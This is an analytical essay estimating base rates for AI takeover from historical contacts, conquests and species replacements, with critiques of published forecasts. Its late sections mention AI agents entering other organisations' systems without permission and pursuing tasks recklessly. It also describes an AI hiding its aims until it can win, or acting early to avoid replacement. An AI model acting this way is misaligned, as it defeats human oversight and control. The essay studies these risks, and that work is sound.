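Contacts that both populations survive can end very differently. More than a million people speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, but Spain ruled their ancestors for three centuries. The Mapuche of southern Chile also survived, and after 1604 they governed themselves. Counting both cases as "coexistence" would hide whether the survivors governed themselves. That difference matters most for AI takeover, because people could lose control to AI without dying out.

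A better scheme records survival and control separately:

| What happened to the resident | Example | Died out? | Lost control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappeared | Neanderthals | Yes | Yes |
| Survived under the newcomer's control | Nahuatl speakers after 1521 | No | Yes |
| Survived and governed itself beside the newcomer | Southern Mapuche after 1604 | No | No |
| Survived, and the newcomer left or died out | Peoples of the coast where Ayllón landed in 1526 | No | No |

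Of the 100 hypothetical contacts described at the start, 20 ended in coexistence. If the newcomer was in control in ten of those, the replacement rate is still 10%, but residents lost control in 20% of all contacts. Counting only extinctions would miss half of the takeovers.

Existing datasets tend to measure either political control or survival. In *State Death*, Fazal (2008) studies the conquest, occupation and annexation of countries, and reports that half of those on a map from 1816 no longer exist. Most of their people did not die with them. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, for example, but the Hanoverians stayed where they were. Butcher and Griffiths's dataset requires a state to have at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty, so it tracks political control. Adding its cases to a list of extinct species, which tracks survival, would produce a rate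 with no clear meaning.

The base rate also depends on the threshold and the period chosen. When Steinhardt raises his threshold from 1% of humanity killed to 10%, the rate falls tenfold, to about 0.2% per year. Fazal finds that states have rarely disappeared since 1945, a change that a single rate for the past two centuries would hide.

### Contacts that have not finished

Leaving out contacts that are still under way can bias the base rate unless successes and failures take equally long. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive at the same time, 50 die out within a few decades, 25 replace the resident after 500 years, and 25 coexist with it permanently. After 200 years, every finished contact is a failure, so a count of finished contacts would put the replacement rate at 0%, when the true rate is 25%.

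Medical researchers handle this with survival analysis, which takes into account how long each case has been observed. When a trial on heart attacks ends, some patients haven't had one. Researchers record that such a patient went, say, four years without a heart attack and stop counting there, rather than treating the patient as permanently safe. Statisticians call this censoring. Similarly, a resident population that has survived 200 years after contact provides evidence about the first 200 years, but not about the next 300.

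A complication arises when a case can end in several ways. A patient who dies of cancer can't have a heart attack later, so *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* calls that death a competing event. In a contact, the newcomer's extinction is a competing event because it rules out a later replacement. (A new arrival would be a new contact.)

The usual method of survival analysis, named Kaplan–Meier after its inventors, treats such a case as if it had merely dropped out of view and might still have the event. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* warns that this overestimates the probability of the event. The error can be large. Suppose that in each century, 10% of the contacts still open end in replacement and 30% end with the newcomer dying out:

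| Century | Open at the start | Replacements | Newcomer dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| All later centuries | 21.6 | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| Total | | 25 | 75 |

The Kaplan–Meier method uses only the rate at which open contacts end in replacement, which is a tenth per century. It gives 65% after ten centuries and eventually 100%. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that such an estimate describes an ideal world without the other outcomes, which here means one where newcomers never die out. The correct measure, cumulative incidence, adds up the replacements that actually happen and comes to 25%.

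Both methods assume that unfinished contacts will turn out like older ones that had lasted equally long. That assumption may be wrong for New Zealand's plants, because their extinction lag could be longer than any contact researchers have followed so far. An honest estimate for these plants would give a rate for a stated period, such as the first 200 years, and leave the final outcome open.

The researcher should choose the study period before looking at the results. Geddes describes an essay in which the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that Chileans would eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and 10% in the next two years. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of that learning. A study that stops at a striking moment has selected on the outcome, even if that moment is just the latest year with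 data.

### Failures that left no record

Even a good rule can only find contacts that somebody recorded. A simple correction for missing failures uses odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures:

$$\text{true odds}=\text{observed odds}\times\frac{\text{share of failures recorded}}{\text{share of successes recorded}}$$

If 80% of recorded contacts succeeded, the observed odds are 4 to 1. If a failure was only a tenth as likely as a success to enter the record, the true odds are 0.4 to 1, a success rate of about 29%. The answer is very sensitive to that ratio:

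| Chance of recording a failure, relative to a success | True success rate when 80% of recorded contacts succeeded |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80% |
| One half | 67% |
| One quarter | 50% |
| One tenth | 29% |
| One twentieth | 17% |

King and Zeng use an equivalent correction for samples that deliberately over-represent rare events. A database of pairs of countries since the Second World War had 303,814 entries, one for each pair in each year, and only 1,042 of them (0.34%) recorded a war. Collecting details on every peaceful entry would be wasteful, so they recommend taking all the wars and a random sample of the peaceful entries, usually no more than two to five times as many, and then correcting the odds. Selecting on the outcome does no harm here because the researcher knows what fraction of each group was sampled.

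King and Zeng also show that in their model the correction changes only the overall level of the odds. A lopsided record can therefore still show how much a trait, such as having local allies, raises a newcomer's odds. This works only if the chance of entering the record depends solely on the outcome, which is rarely assured for historical records. Suppose 10 of 100 small expeditions succeed, and 30 of 100 large ones do. Historians know of every success and every failure of a large expedition, but only nine of the 90 failures of small ones. Small expeditions then appear to succeed 53% of the time (10 of 19) and large ones 30%, so a small force wrongly looks like an advantage.

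Nobody knows the recording rates for most historical contacts, but two independent lists can be used to estimate them. If one archive lists 30 failed expeditions, another lists 20, and 12 appear in both, then the first archive includes 12 of the second's 20, or 60%. Its 30 are therefore about 60% of all failed expeditions, which puts the total at about 50. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Both archives may over-represent the same famous disasters, which would make the estimated total too low.

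If the record contains no failures, the formula leaves the success rate at 100% whatever the ratio. Failures may still have been common. If ten expeditions succeeded, ten failed, and each failure had a 10% chance of leaving a trace, there is a 35% chance that no failure would be on record. The conditional likelihood can sometimes recover the winner's advantage from such a record, but estimating the base rate requires a search for the missing failures.

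### Errors that hide replacements

Correcting only for missing failures would tilt the count the other way, because several errors make replacement look rarer than it is.

Trivial contacts are the easiest to overlook. King and Zeng's database includes pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little to do with each other and no realistic prospect of war. Adding 900 contacts with no realistic prospect of replacement to the hundred invented ones would lower the replacement rate from 10% to 1%, even though the outcomes of the original hundred stayed the same. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to include a case without the outcome only if the outcome was possible.

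That advice is sound but easy to abuse, because failures tend to look impossible afterwards. De Soto, who had seen Peru fall, evidently considered his expedition to Florida a real attempt at conquest, but someone could argue that it never was one because Florida had no central government to capture. A threshold that an observer could have applied at the time, such as a hundred armed people with orders to stay, is harder to manipulate. King and Zeng add that a rate calculated only from relevant pairs no longer applies to all pairs.

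Weak newcomers cause a similar problem. Suppose ten of the hundred invented newcomers had a large advantage from the start and five of them won, as did five of the other 90. Strong newcomers would then have won 50% of the time, and the overall rate of 10% would badly understate the danger from one. Counting only strong newcomers makes the cases more relevant but leaves just ten of them, so the data are compatible with any rate from about 19% to 81%.

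Completed replacements can also be missing from the record, because the losing population may leave no trace. Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023), in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, estimated that about 1,430 bird species have died out in the past 126,000 years, almost all of them probably with some human involvement, and that 788 of these (55%) remain undiscovered. They compared the number of extinct species found on different island groups with the amount of fossil research done there, then predicted how many would be known from each group if it had been studied as much as New Zealand.

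The same odds formula applies to birds, with the recording rates reversed. About 10,865 bird species are alive today and researchers know of about 640 extinct ones, which suggests that 5.6% have been lost. Since researchers have found only 45% of the extinct species, the true figure is 11.6%. It could be higher, because Cooke and colleagues assumed that no species had disappeared unnoticed from the continents.

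The record of the hundred inventions that never killed everybody is an extreme case of selection bias, because a catastrophe would have left no one to count it. Imagine 1,000 planets with a 1% risk of extinction per century and 1,000 with no risk. After 100 centuries, about 366 of the risky planets still have inhabitants, and historians on all 1,366 inhabited planets find that nothing has ever wiped out their population. They can't tell from this history which kind of planet they live on. Their survival favours the safe kind by about 2.7 to 1 if they are entitled to count it as evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether they are.

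Smaller disasters, which leave witnesses, offer some indirect evidence. Steinhardt found that among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, those with ten times the death rate were roughly a tenth as frequent. Extending that pattern to extinction is a guess, because whatever could kill everyone may differ in kind from the wars, famines and epidemics in the data.

### No neutral reference class

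After all these corrections, the forecaster still has to decide which past contacts resemble the new one, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only ten paid for. Nine of the ten former boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we compare him with everyone there, 33% if with the Canadians, and 10% if with the scouts. Old advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable data, but the narrowest class here contains only Alfred.

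Roth and Tolbert adapt their definition of the reference class problem from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. In his view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so it makes no sense to ask for the chance that Alfred paid without saying what we are taking as given. On this view, contact events have no single base rate, because the rate depends on what we take as given.

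Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about forecasts that cover many cases. If two models give very different predictions for many hospital patients, the hospital can check what happened to the patients the models disagree about. At least one model will be wrong about that group, and its makers can correct it. Forecasters could do the same for influenza mutations or introduced plants, which arrive by the thousand. However, Roth and Tolbert say the problem remains for a single case, and humanity's first contact with AI systems able to take over would be one.

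Anyone can pick the reference class that gives the desired answer, so a sceptic could conclude that base rates for such a case are worthless. The best reply is to write down several defensible rules before counting, apply all of them, and publish the whole range. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that some rules for choosing cases are much more reliable than others for working out causes, and forecasters can immediately exclude any rule that selects on the outcome. If the remaining rules give base rates between 5% and 30%, the forecaster still can't name the right figure, but has good reason to reject an argument that starts from 100% or from zero.

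The rules have to answer the same question, though. For the conquests, 41% is a rate per attempt and 76% is a rate per target, so they measure different quantities. Some ranges will also be too wide to help. Alfred's runs from 10% to 99%, and counting more carefully at the rodeo would not narrow it.

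## How much would a fairer base rate change forecasts of AI takeover?

Arguments about AI takeover use history mostly as an analogy. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the best-known one in three steps. The first is that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, because we are more intelligent than other animals. The second is that we would lose control of the future if a more intelligent "species" appeared. The third is that AI will be that species.

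The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that we anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the argument more briefly: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He adds that the argument is very far from airtight.

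This argument's weakness is that it starts from the one species that took over the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Some animal species has always been the most intelligent alive, but none before humans controlled the rest. A defender can answer that intelligence gives control only above some threshold, which humans alone have passed. That is plausible, but it leaves only one case, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

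AI Impacts also lists the objection that humans came to dominate because we store and share knowledge through culture, rather than because individuals are so clever. The failed dispersals fit this, since *Homo sapiens* existed for more than 200,000 years before replacing the Neanderthals. But AI systems train on a large part of that stored knowledge, which makes the objection less reassuring.

### Lists of takeovers and lists of truces

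*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay by James Miller on the forum LessWrong, pairs historical cases with thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong. Its section on takeover has about 20 examples, including Cortés, Pizarro, the Norman conquest of England, the Bolsheviks, the East India Company, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after the board fired him. In every example, someone gained power. The closest to failures are those who later fell, such as Napoleon and Julius Caesar.

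Miller wants to show that worries about AI follow patterns that have already caused harm. Examples of successful takeovers are enough to show this, as they were for Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can sometimes conquer large regions. But Miller also writes that a smarter and better organised newcomer "typically rebuilds the environment to suit its own ends". That is a claim about frequency, which successful cases alone can't support, and failures of the same kinds are easy to find. Italy invaded Ethiopia during the Scramble for Africa and lost at Adwa in 1896. Communists tried to seize Berlin in January 1919 and lost within days, and those who took power in Hungary that March kept it for about four months. Miller's examples of invasive species are rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes in Guam and rats on islands, but few introduced species are known to have wiped out a native one.

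In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez lists examples of coexistence rather than replacement. He argues that agents with conflicting goals mostly end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. Humans could wipe out jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else, and we hardly notice plankton. He concludes that even a powerful AI with bad goals would most likely treat us in one of these ways.

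Brennan-Marquez's cases are selected too. Bees, jellyfish and plankton can serve as examples because they survived, and most of them never competed with us. Including them, like including other trivial contacts, makes replacement look rarer than it is. Animals that lived on land people wanted did much worse. He also treats domestication as a good outcome, giving the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to hunt. If we record control separately from survival, the cats count as having lost control.

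He also argues that greater capability shouldn't change the odds, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction. But it could well help with some of these more than others. Machinery made it much easier to clear a forest, but the main drawback of leaving the forest alone is going without the farmland, and machinery did nothing to reduce that drawback.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

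The most thorough attempt to turn such comparisons into numbers is a report from 2023 that won a second prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking. For each class he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of human resources that AGI would control, or both. These are his 50-year figures:

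| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: mean | Resources: range | Resources: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% | near 0–50% | 5.99% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | | |
| Governments and corporations | | | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Past inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.94% | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 34–69% | 30.5% |
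| Product defects | near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | | |

(For inventions, the "resources" columns give the chance that an invention transforms the world. For products, the "extinction" columns give the share with a serious defect.)

The means are weighted averages, and Freitas-Groff chose the weights by judgement. He also gives geometric means, which fall sharply when some estimates are very small. For the species class, the geometric mean is 0.524%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary mean. Some of the arithmetic looks wrong, since AI's mean share of the economy is below the low end of its range. He calls the exercise rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

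He puts the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from 0.03% to 4%. He estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of current human resources, with means from 16% to 26%. He concludes that the risk deserves serious concern, but that most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. He adds that people should worry more if they give more weight to what humans did to other animals.

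In the species class, the base rate depends heavily on whether newcomers that caused no known extinctions are counted. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had caused an extinction, so he divided the 50% by the eight living great ape species and got 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species instead gave 0.11%. He used all three figures along with others, such as the finding that each additional introduced mammal predator raised an island bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

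Dividing by eight is a reasonable correction for using humans to represent every intelligent species, but dividing by 450 is too large a correction, because it counts the arrival of each lemur and marmoset species as an event that could have wiped out the mammoths.

Freitas-Groff's other extinction estimates mostly include non-events already. He compares defective products with all products, and AI disasters with all AI companies, patents or papers. For inventions, he starts from a neutral assumption and then counts *n* threatening inventions that caused no extinction, which gives a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2) for the next one. Applied to the hundred harmless inventions of Alexander's imagined opponent, the same formula gives about 0.5% instead of zero. Adding failed invasions to Freitas-Groff's averages would therefore correct for the same bias twice, except in the undivided human figures and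 perhaps those for governments and corporations, which are the forms of organisation that prevailed.

Hominins seem a closer match than mammoths, because humans and AI would compete for much the same things, as Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did. Freitas-Groff considered hominins but left them out because the base rate was too unclear. He thought climate explained most of the extinctions, and he did not count a species as extinct if *Homo sapiens* had absorbed it through interbreeding. That left one of about 18 species in our genus that *Homo sapiens* might have driven extinct, or 6%, close to his figure for species in general.

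Alexander got 100% from many of the same fossils. The 6% figure is probably too low, because many of the 18 species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed. Perhaps six overlapped with us, and all of them are extinct. The rate is 17% if we caused one of those extinctions and 100% if we caused all six, so Freitas-Groff seems right to leave the class out.

### Twelve successes and thirty failures

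A small calculation shows how far the failures can move a base rate. All its numbers are illustrative. Take Alexander's dozen replacements at face value, and start from the same neutral assumption that Freitas-Groff used for inventions. Statisticians call it a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and it works as if the forecaster had already seen half a success and half a failure. After *k* successes in *n* contacts, the estimate for the next contact is

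$$\frac{k+0.5}{n+1}$$

Twelve successes out of twelve give an estimate of 12.5/13, or 96%. If a search then turns up 30 contacts in which the newcomer failed, the estimate falls to 12.5/43, or 29%.

| Failures found | Estimated chance that the next newcomer succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 60 | 17% |

The first few failures change the estimate most. The first six lower it by 30 points, while going from 30 to 60 lowers it by only 12. So a forecaster whose list contains only successes gains a lot from even a quick search for failures.

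The prior hardly matters once the data include failures. A flat prior, which adds one success and one failure to the data, gives a rate of 93% without the failures and 30% with them. Dependence between the cases matters more. With 42 independent contacts, the data are consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 43%. If the contacts are so closely related that they count as only 14 independent ones, with the same proportion of successes, the range widens to about 10% to 55%.

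### Will there be a contest?

Even the corrected 29% is not a forecast of AI takeover, because it assumes that a newcomer is already trying to displace someone. A forecast needs two parts:

$$P(\text{takeover})=P(\text{a contest begins})\times P(\text{the newcomer wins it})$$

Here a contest means that an AI system acts to take control against human wishes and has some realistic chance of getting it.

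Carlsmith's 2021 report divides the question more finely. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that aligned agents (ones with the goals their makers intended) would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some misaligned agents would seek power in ways that did great damage. Each figure assumes that the previous steps have happened, so the chance of a contest is the product of the four, about 13.5%. He then gave a 40% chance that this would grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. His overall estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

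Historical base rates can replace only the 40%. Leaving out the final step, which concerns how bad the outcome would be, the forecasts are as follows (the columns for 1% and 50% are invented):

| Chance that the newcomer wins | Contest 1% likely | Contest 13.5% likely | Contest 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96%, from 12 successes out of 12 | 1.0% | 13% | 48% |
| 40%, Carlsmith's judgement | 0.4% | 5.4% | 20% |
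| 29%, from 12 successes out of 42 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 15% |

Counting the failures divides every forecast in the top row by about 3.3. That is a big change, but the chance that a contest begins makes a fiftyfold difference across the same table. Two people who accept exactly the same history can therefore still disagree enormously about AI. (The table also assumes a single contest. With three independent ones, the 29% becomes 64%.)

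The list of Spanish and Portuguese expeditions can't inform the first part, because it includes only people who had already set out to take land. Adding the merchants, missionaries and castaways who arrived with no such plan would show what share of newcomers wanted to conquer. That share would be weak evidence about AI, because the newcomers' motives came from human nature and the society that sent them, whereas an AI system's goals come from its training.

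The case for expecting a contest is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to predict a takeover. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One would also have to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to show this.

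Thorstad is right that this needs its own argument, but some of his evidence is weak. He asked a language model to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what an agent will do during a long task when a rule gets in its way.

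### Losing control without dying out

The calculation so far counts every contact without a completed replacement as a failure for the newcomer. Suppose that in ten of the 30 added cases the resident survived but came under the newcomer's control, as the Nahuatl speakers of Mexico did. Residents then lost control in 22 of the 42 contacts, and the estimate is 22.5/43, or 52%. This is still lower than the uncorrected 96%, but the drop is only about two thirds as large as before. With Carlsmith's 13.5% chance of a contest, the forecast is 7% for loss of control, compared with 4% for replacement.

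Conquest is the more relevant history for disempowerment, the outcome Carlsmith was estimating, because most conquered peoples survived. Replacing his 40% with the rates for the Spanish and Portuguese expeditions gives a forecast of 5.5% using the rate per attempt (41%) and 10% using the rate per target (76%). The per-attempt rate leaves his forecast almost unchanged because he had not assumed that newcomers nearly always win. The closeness of 40% and 41% is a coincidence, but it shows that the correction mainly affects people who began with a list of winners.

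Freitas-Groff also found that control by AI was much more likely than extinction, but his measure is broader than takeover. It covers any resources that AI controls, including those it manages the way people want. His comparison class, for example, includes American governments, which spend about 44% of the country's GDP even though voters can remove them.

The two-part forecast also leaves out the possibility of a slow handover. The East India Company, one of Miller's examples, began as a trading firm and gradually acquired an army, courts and the right to collect taxes. If people hand more and more decisions to AI because it makes better decisions than they do, control could pass to AI without an obvious contest. Counting expeditions or invasions would not help estimate the odds of such a handover.

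### When the advantage is very large

Many people who worry about AI would object to this whole exercise. They expect AI to be further above us than we are above gorillas, so they think the right comparison is with newcomers who had an advantage of that size, not with de Soto in Florida, who had better weapons than the residents and little else.

The objection is fair, because it selects cases by something an observer could see before contact. History also partly supports it. Half of megafauna species survived the arrival of humans, but the survivors did not keep control of the land, and most now depend on human restraint. Europeans conquered the Americas, where the gap in technology was widest, far sooner than other regions, although disease may explain part of the difference.

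To see where the correction stops mattering, suppose that a newcomer with an overwhelming advantage wins 95% of the time and any other newcomer wins 29% of the time. The overall chance then depends on which kind of contest we expect:

| Chance that the AI has an overwhelming advantage | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 100% | 95% |

These numbers are also illustrative. Someone who is 90% sure that the contest would be hopelessly one-sided should put the chance of losing at 88%, close to the 96% from the uncorrected history. Counting failed expeditions barely changes that person's estimate, but it cuts the estimate to less than a third for someone who expects a modest advantage.

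Arguments from Cortés and arguments from gorillas therefore don't strengthen each other. Kokotajlo argued that a modest advantage can be enough, but attempts with only a modest advantage often fail. The gorilla problem assumes an enormous advantage, which makes the high success rate more believable, but one first has to show that AI would have such an advantage.

A large advantage also doesn't guarantee victory. Even a strongly favoured gene variant usually dies out if it starts as a single copy. AI probably wouldn't face that danger, because companies run many copies of the same model. But AI systems might be vulnerable in another way, because they depend on people to run data centres, power stations and chip factories. Invading species don't usually depend on the residents to survive.

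The effect on forecasts depends heavily on when an AI system would attempt a takeover. A capable system that wanted control could hide its aims until it was strong enough to win. Failed attempts would then be rare, and most contests would be one-sided. But a system that expected its developers to replace it with a newer model would have a reason to act early, even if it might lose. Conquistadors had little choice about when to try, so their record doesn't help us judge which case is more likely.

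### Evidence from 2026

An AI model that is unable to take over won't do so whether it wants to or not, so its good behaviour isn't evidence of what it wants. Such models should be treated like the lemurs and marmosets, not counted as failures for the newcomer. If someone added 200 of them as failures to Alexander's twelve successes, the estimate would fall from 96% to 6%.

The best public assessments suggest that current models fall mostly into this category. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its Claude models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models in the summer of 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating to "low".

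METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked that conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Still, if limited capabilities keep the risk low, each year without a takeover is weak evidence about more capable systems.

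Those limits are also shifting. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises an earlier METR study of AI agents used inside four companies in February and March 2026. The study found that the agents could plausibly have started a small operation outside their developers' control, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided much more private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

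In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, in many cases during security tests. None of the agents could have displaced the people it encountered, so these incidents are not contact events as defined here. They should not go into the base rate, either as failed takeovers or as small successes.

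These incidents are more useful for estimating the chance that a contest begins. Anthropic concluded that in four of them its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The recklessness shows a willingness to cross boundaries to finish a job, which weakens the reassurance from Thorstad's cancer example, but it doesn't show that the models wanted power for themselves. Companies have begun to reduce the opportunities for such behavior. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet in October.

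### Do current forecasts use history?

If forecasters already relied on lists of completed replacements, correcting those lists would lower their published numbers. Few of them seem to. The most detailed recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the median answers of four leading AI models, alongside those of a panel of human experts, on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity:

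| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When the models assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than they expected, their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The Institute presents the figures as judgements and defends them by pointing to the models' success on other forecasting questions. It does not derive them from a class of past events, so there is no historical rate to correct. The question also differs from takeover, since AI could kill a tenth of humanity without gaining control, or gain control without killing anyone. (The Institute asks the models about disempowerment separately.)

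The same announcement says that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of human extinction at 25%. That estimate is also a personal judgement, with no published base rate to support it.

History did play a part in an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 forecasters and experts tried to find out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived.

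Both starting points are reference classes, and a fair count would cast doubt on each. Large mammals are the victims of humans, the most successful newcomer we know. Every surviving civilisation would have a long record of slow change, and ours comes mostly from periods without anything like AI. Nobody can say how much the 20% or the 0.12% would change, because neither group calculated its figure from a count of cases.

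The sceptics' low figure also depended on how fast they expected AI to improve. Most of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had. If limited capabilities are the main thing keeping the risk low, as METR's reviewers believe, that error matters more than which past replacements a forecaster counts.

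AI forecasters could eventually help with the two-part calculation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. No one yet knows whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as how likely an AI system would be to win a contest for control if one began.
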